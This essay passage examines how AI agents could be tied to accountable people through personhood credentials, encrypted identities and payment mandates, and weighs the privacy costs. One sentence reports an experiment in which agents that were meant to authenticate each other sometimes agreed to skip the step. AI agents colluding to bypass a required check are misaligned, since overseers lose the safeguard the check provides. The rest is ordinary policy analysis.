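Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way for people to prove online that they are real without giving up their privacy. The credential shows that its holder is a person, distinct from every other holder, without revealing who they are.

Suppose a programmer named Idris wants a personhood credential. He goes to an issuer, which might be a government office or a private organisation. The issuer checks that he is a real person who has not already received a credential, perhaps using his passport or a scan of his eye. His phone then generates a secret number, which the issuer signs without seeing it.

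When Idris joins a code-hosting site, his phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a signed secret, without revealing the secret. The phone also calculates a pseudonym from the secret and the site's name. He always gets the same pseudonym on that site, so he can't open a second account there. He gets a different one on any other site, and the sites can't match the two, even if they compare records with each other and with the issuer.

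The limit of one account per person depends on the issuer as well as the mathematics. If someone can trick the issuer into giving them five credentials, they can open five accounts. A site that accepts credentials from three issuers may also have to let one person open three accounts.

A site that attaches this proof to agents has to decide what to count. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that an agent's uniqueness would have to be defined by its model, operator and declared capabilities, since it has no body. But an operator can change the model or the capabilities in minutes, so it makes more sense to count operators. A site could allow three agents for each pseudonym. Under that limit, if Moltbook's 17,000 owners were all different people, they could have registered at most 51,000 agents instead of 1.5 million.

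The proof should also be compulsory and checked by ordinary software. *Toward Web 4.0* describes an experiment in which agents were supposed to authenticate each other but sometimes agreed to skip the step.

Suppose Idris's agent publishes a false accusation. The site can ban his pseudonym, and he can't return under another. But the victim has nobody to sue, because the site doesn't know his name and the issuer can't tell which of its credentials belongs to the pseudonym.

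### Opening an identity under set conditions

A site that wanted to help victims could also require Idris to supply his name in encrypted form when he registers his agent, with proof that it matches the name his issuer checked. Only an outside trustee would hold the key, and it would decrypt the name if a court ordered it. The victim could then sue. To make abuse harder, the key could be split between two trustees in different countries, so that neither could decrypt the name alone.

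This would sacrifice some of the privacy that makes personhood credentials attractive, because there would now be a hidden link between Idris and his pseudonym. If any complaint were enough to reveal that link, people could use complaints to unmask critics, but if a court order were necessary, most victims of small harms would never learn who was behind the pseudonym.

Under either version, people could also lend out their credentials. Someone short of money might let a stranger use theirs for $50. If the stranger's agent caused harm, the ban would fall on the lender, and a trustee would reveal the lender's name. Issuers could make credentials harder to transfer, for instance by requiring a face scan at each use, but a lender could do the scan when the stranger set up the account.

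### Signing for a purchase

Payment companies can build on the checks that banks already make. Suppose Leila wants hiking boots in size 39, for no more than $150, and asks her agent to buy them overnight. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, she signs a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy. If she were present for the purchase, she could sign the exact basket instead.

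The agent finds a pair for $140. It signs its requests using Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, also from 2025, so that the shop can tell it apart from an unknown bot. The agent presents the mandate, the shop and the payment company confirm that the boots meet its conditions, and the payment company charges Leila's card.

A mandate is evidence of what Leila agreed to, but it doesn't decide who pays if something goes wrong. That depends on the law and the card network's rules. For credit cards, US federal law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the customer did not benefit. The likely outcomes for Leila are:

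| What happens | What the records show | Who probably bears the charge |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys $140 boots and Leila dislikes them | The purchase met her conditions | Leila, unless the shop takes returns |
| The agent buys $210 boots | The price was above her limit | The shop or a payment company |
| A thief steals her phone and signs a new mandate | A valid signature that she didn't make | The card issuer or the shop, apart from at most $50 |
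| The boots never arrive | What the shop agreed to deliver | The shop |

The outcome is least certain for the $210 purchase. The card issuer might argue that Leila gave the agent apparent authority by connecting it to her card. But the shop would have known about the limit from the mandate, as it would from a delegation credential. Without a mandate, the shop would have a much better case.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) identifies several ways a valid signature can be misleading. The agent might act after its user's authority has ended, or the transaction might differ from the one a person approved. Spending limits can also fail if two requests arrive together. An agent with a $200 budget could make two $150 purchases in the same second if each were checked against the full $200.

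Their protocol sets the money aside before approving a payment, then issues a single-use permission for that exact transaction. A new payee or a larger amount requires a person's biometric approval. The protocol's designers all work for ChainIT, which sells identity and payment services, and their paper describes the design but reports no results from its use. The problem with simultaneous requests is real, though, and setting money aside first is a sensible solution.

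Tying an agent to a person is much easier when the agent pays from an account. Leila's bank had to verify her identity before opening hers. The card company can collect the money without suing her, and the shop has reason to demand a mandate because without one it could lose both the boots and the payment. A volunteer project that receives a free bug fix has none of these advantages. It would have to pay for identity checks itself, and it would have no contributor's account from which to collect damages.

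### What compulsory identification would cost

The main objection to making everyone identify themselves is that it would end anonymous contribution, and some contributors have good reason to be anonymous. In March 2022, police in Belarus detained Mark Bernstein, a prolific editor of the Russian-language Wikipedia, after a Telegram channel published his personal details. Someone who helps write software for evading censorship may face a similar risk. A law that forced sites to collect names would create a list that governments could demand and thieves could steal. The Moltbook leak exposed about 35,000 email addresses, and leaking a database of passports would have been much more dangerous.

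Identifying only the operators of agents may not spare human contributors from identity checks. Operators could pass their agents off as people, and the site would then be under pressure to check everybody.

Personhood credentials are a better answer because a site can use them to check that everyone is a person without learning any names. The kernel already accepts contributors under known pseudonyms, and a credential could show that each one belongs to a different person. Credentials would still give issuers considerable power. A hostile government could refuse them to its opponents, and police could force someone to unlock their phone and reveal their pseudonyms. People without documents might be unable to get a credential. Several independent issuers would reduce these risks but weaken the limit on how many accounts one person can have.

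Supporters of encrypted names can reply that anonymity would end only when a court found good reason. That safeguard depends on independent courts. A dissident in a country without them would have to trust the trustees to refuse orders from their own government, perhaps for decades.

The risk-based checks that Otsuka and colleagues suggest would also limit the loss of privacy. Leila's bank already knows who she is, so a mandate takes away little of her privacy, and a site could let people make a few edits a day without proof of personhood. An encyclopedia or a free software project would seem to lose more than it gains by requiring every contributor's name to prevent a single harmful post.

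### What the operator stands to lose

In the earlier made-up example, where a month's review costs $400, skipping the review stops being worthwhile once the expected loss from skipping it exceeds $400.

A Moltbook claim falls far short of this for someone who used a throwaway X account. It might be enough for a company whose reputation on X is worth $20,000, because even a 2% monthly chance of losing that reputation is an expected loss of $400 a month.

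A personhood credential can give an anonymous operator a reason to review their agent's work. A one-year ban on their pseudonym would cost them $2,400, the same as a ban on a verified name, which is enough to make review worthwhile if the monthly chance of a ban is above about 17%. But if they can rent another credential for $100, even a guaranteed ban would cost them only that much, and they would skip review.

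Payment mandates tie a person to an agent more strongly, but may lead to less supervision. If Leila limits her agent to $150 a month, its mistakes can cost her roughly that much at most, so she has no financial reason to spend $400 on checking its purchases. This is probably fine for boots, because the limit caps the loss even if nobody is watching. But a spending limit would not restrict the harm an agent's blog post could do, because the post costs nothing to publish.
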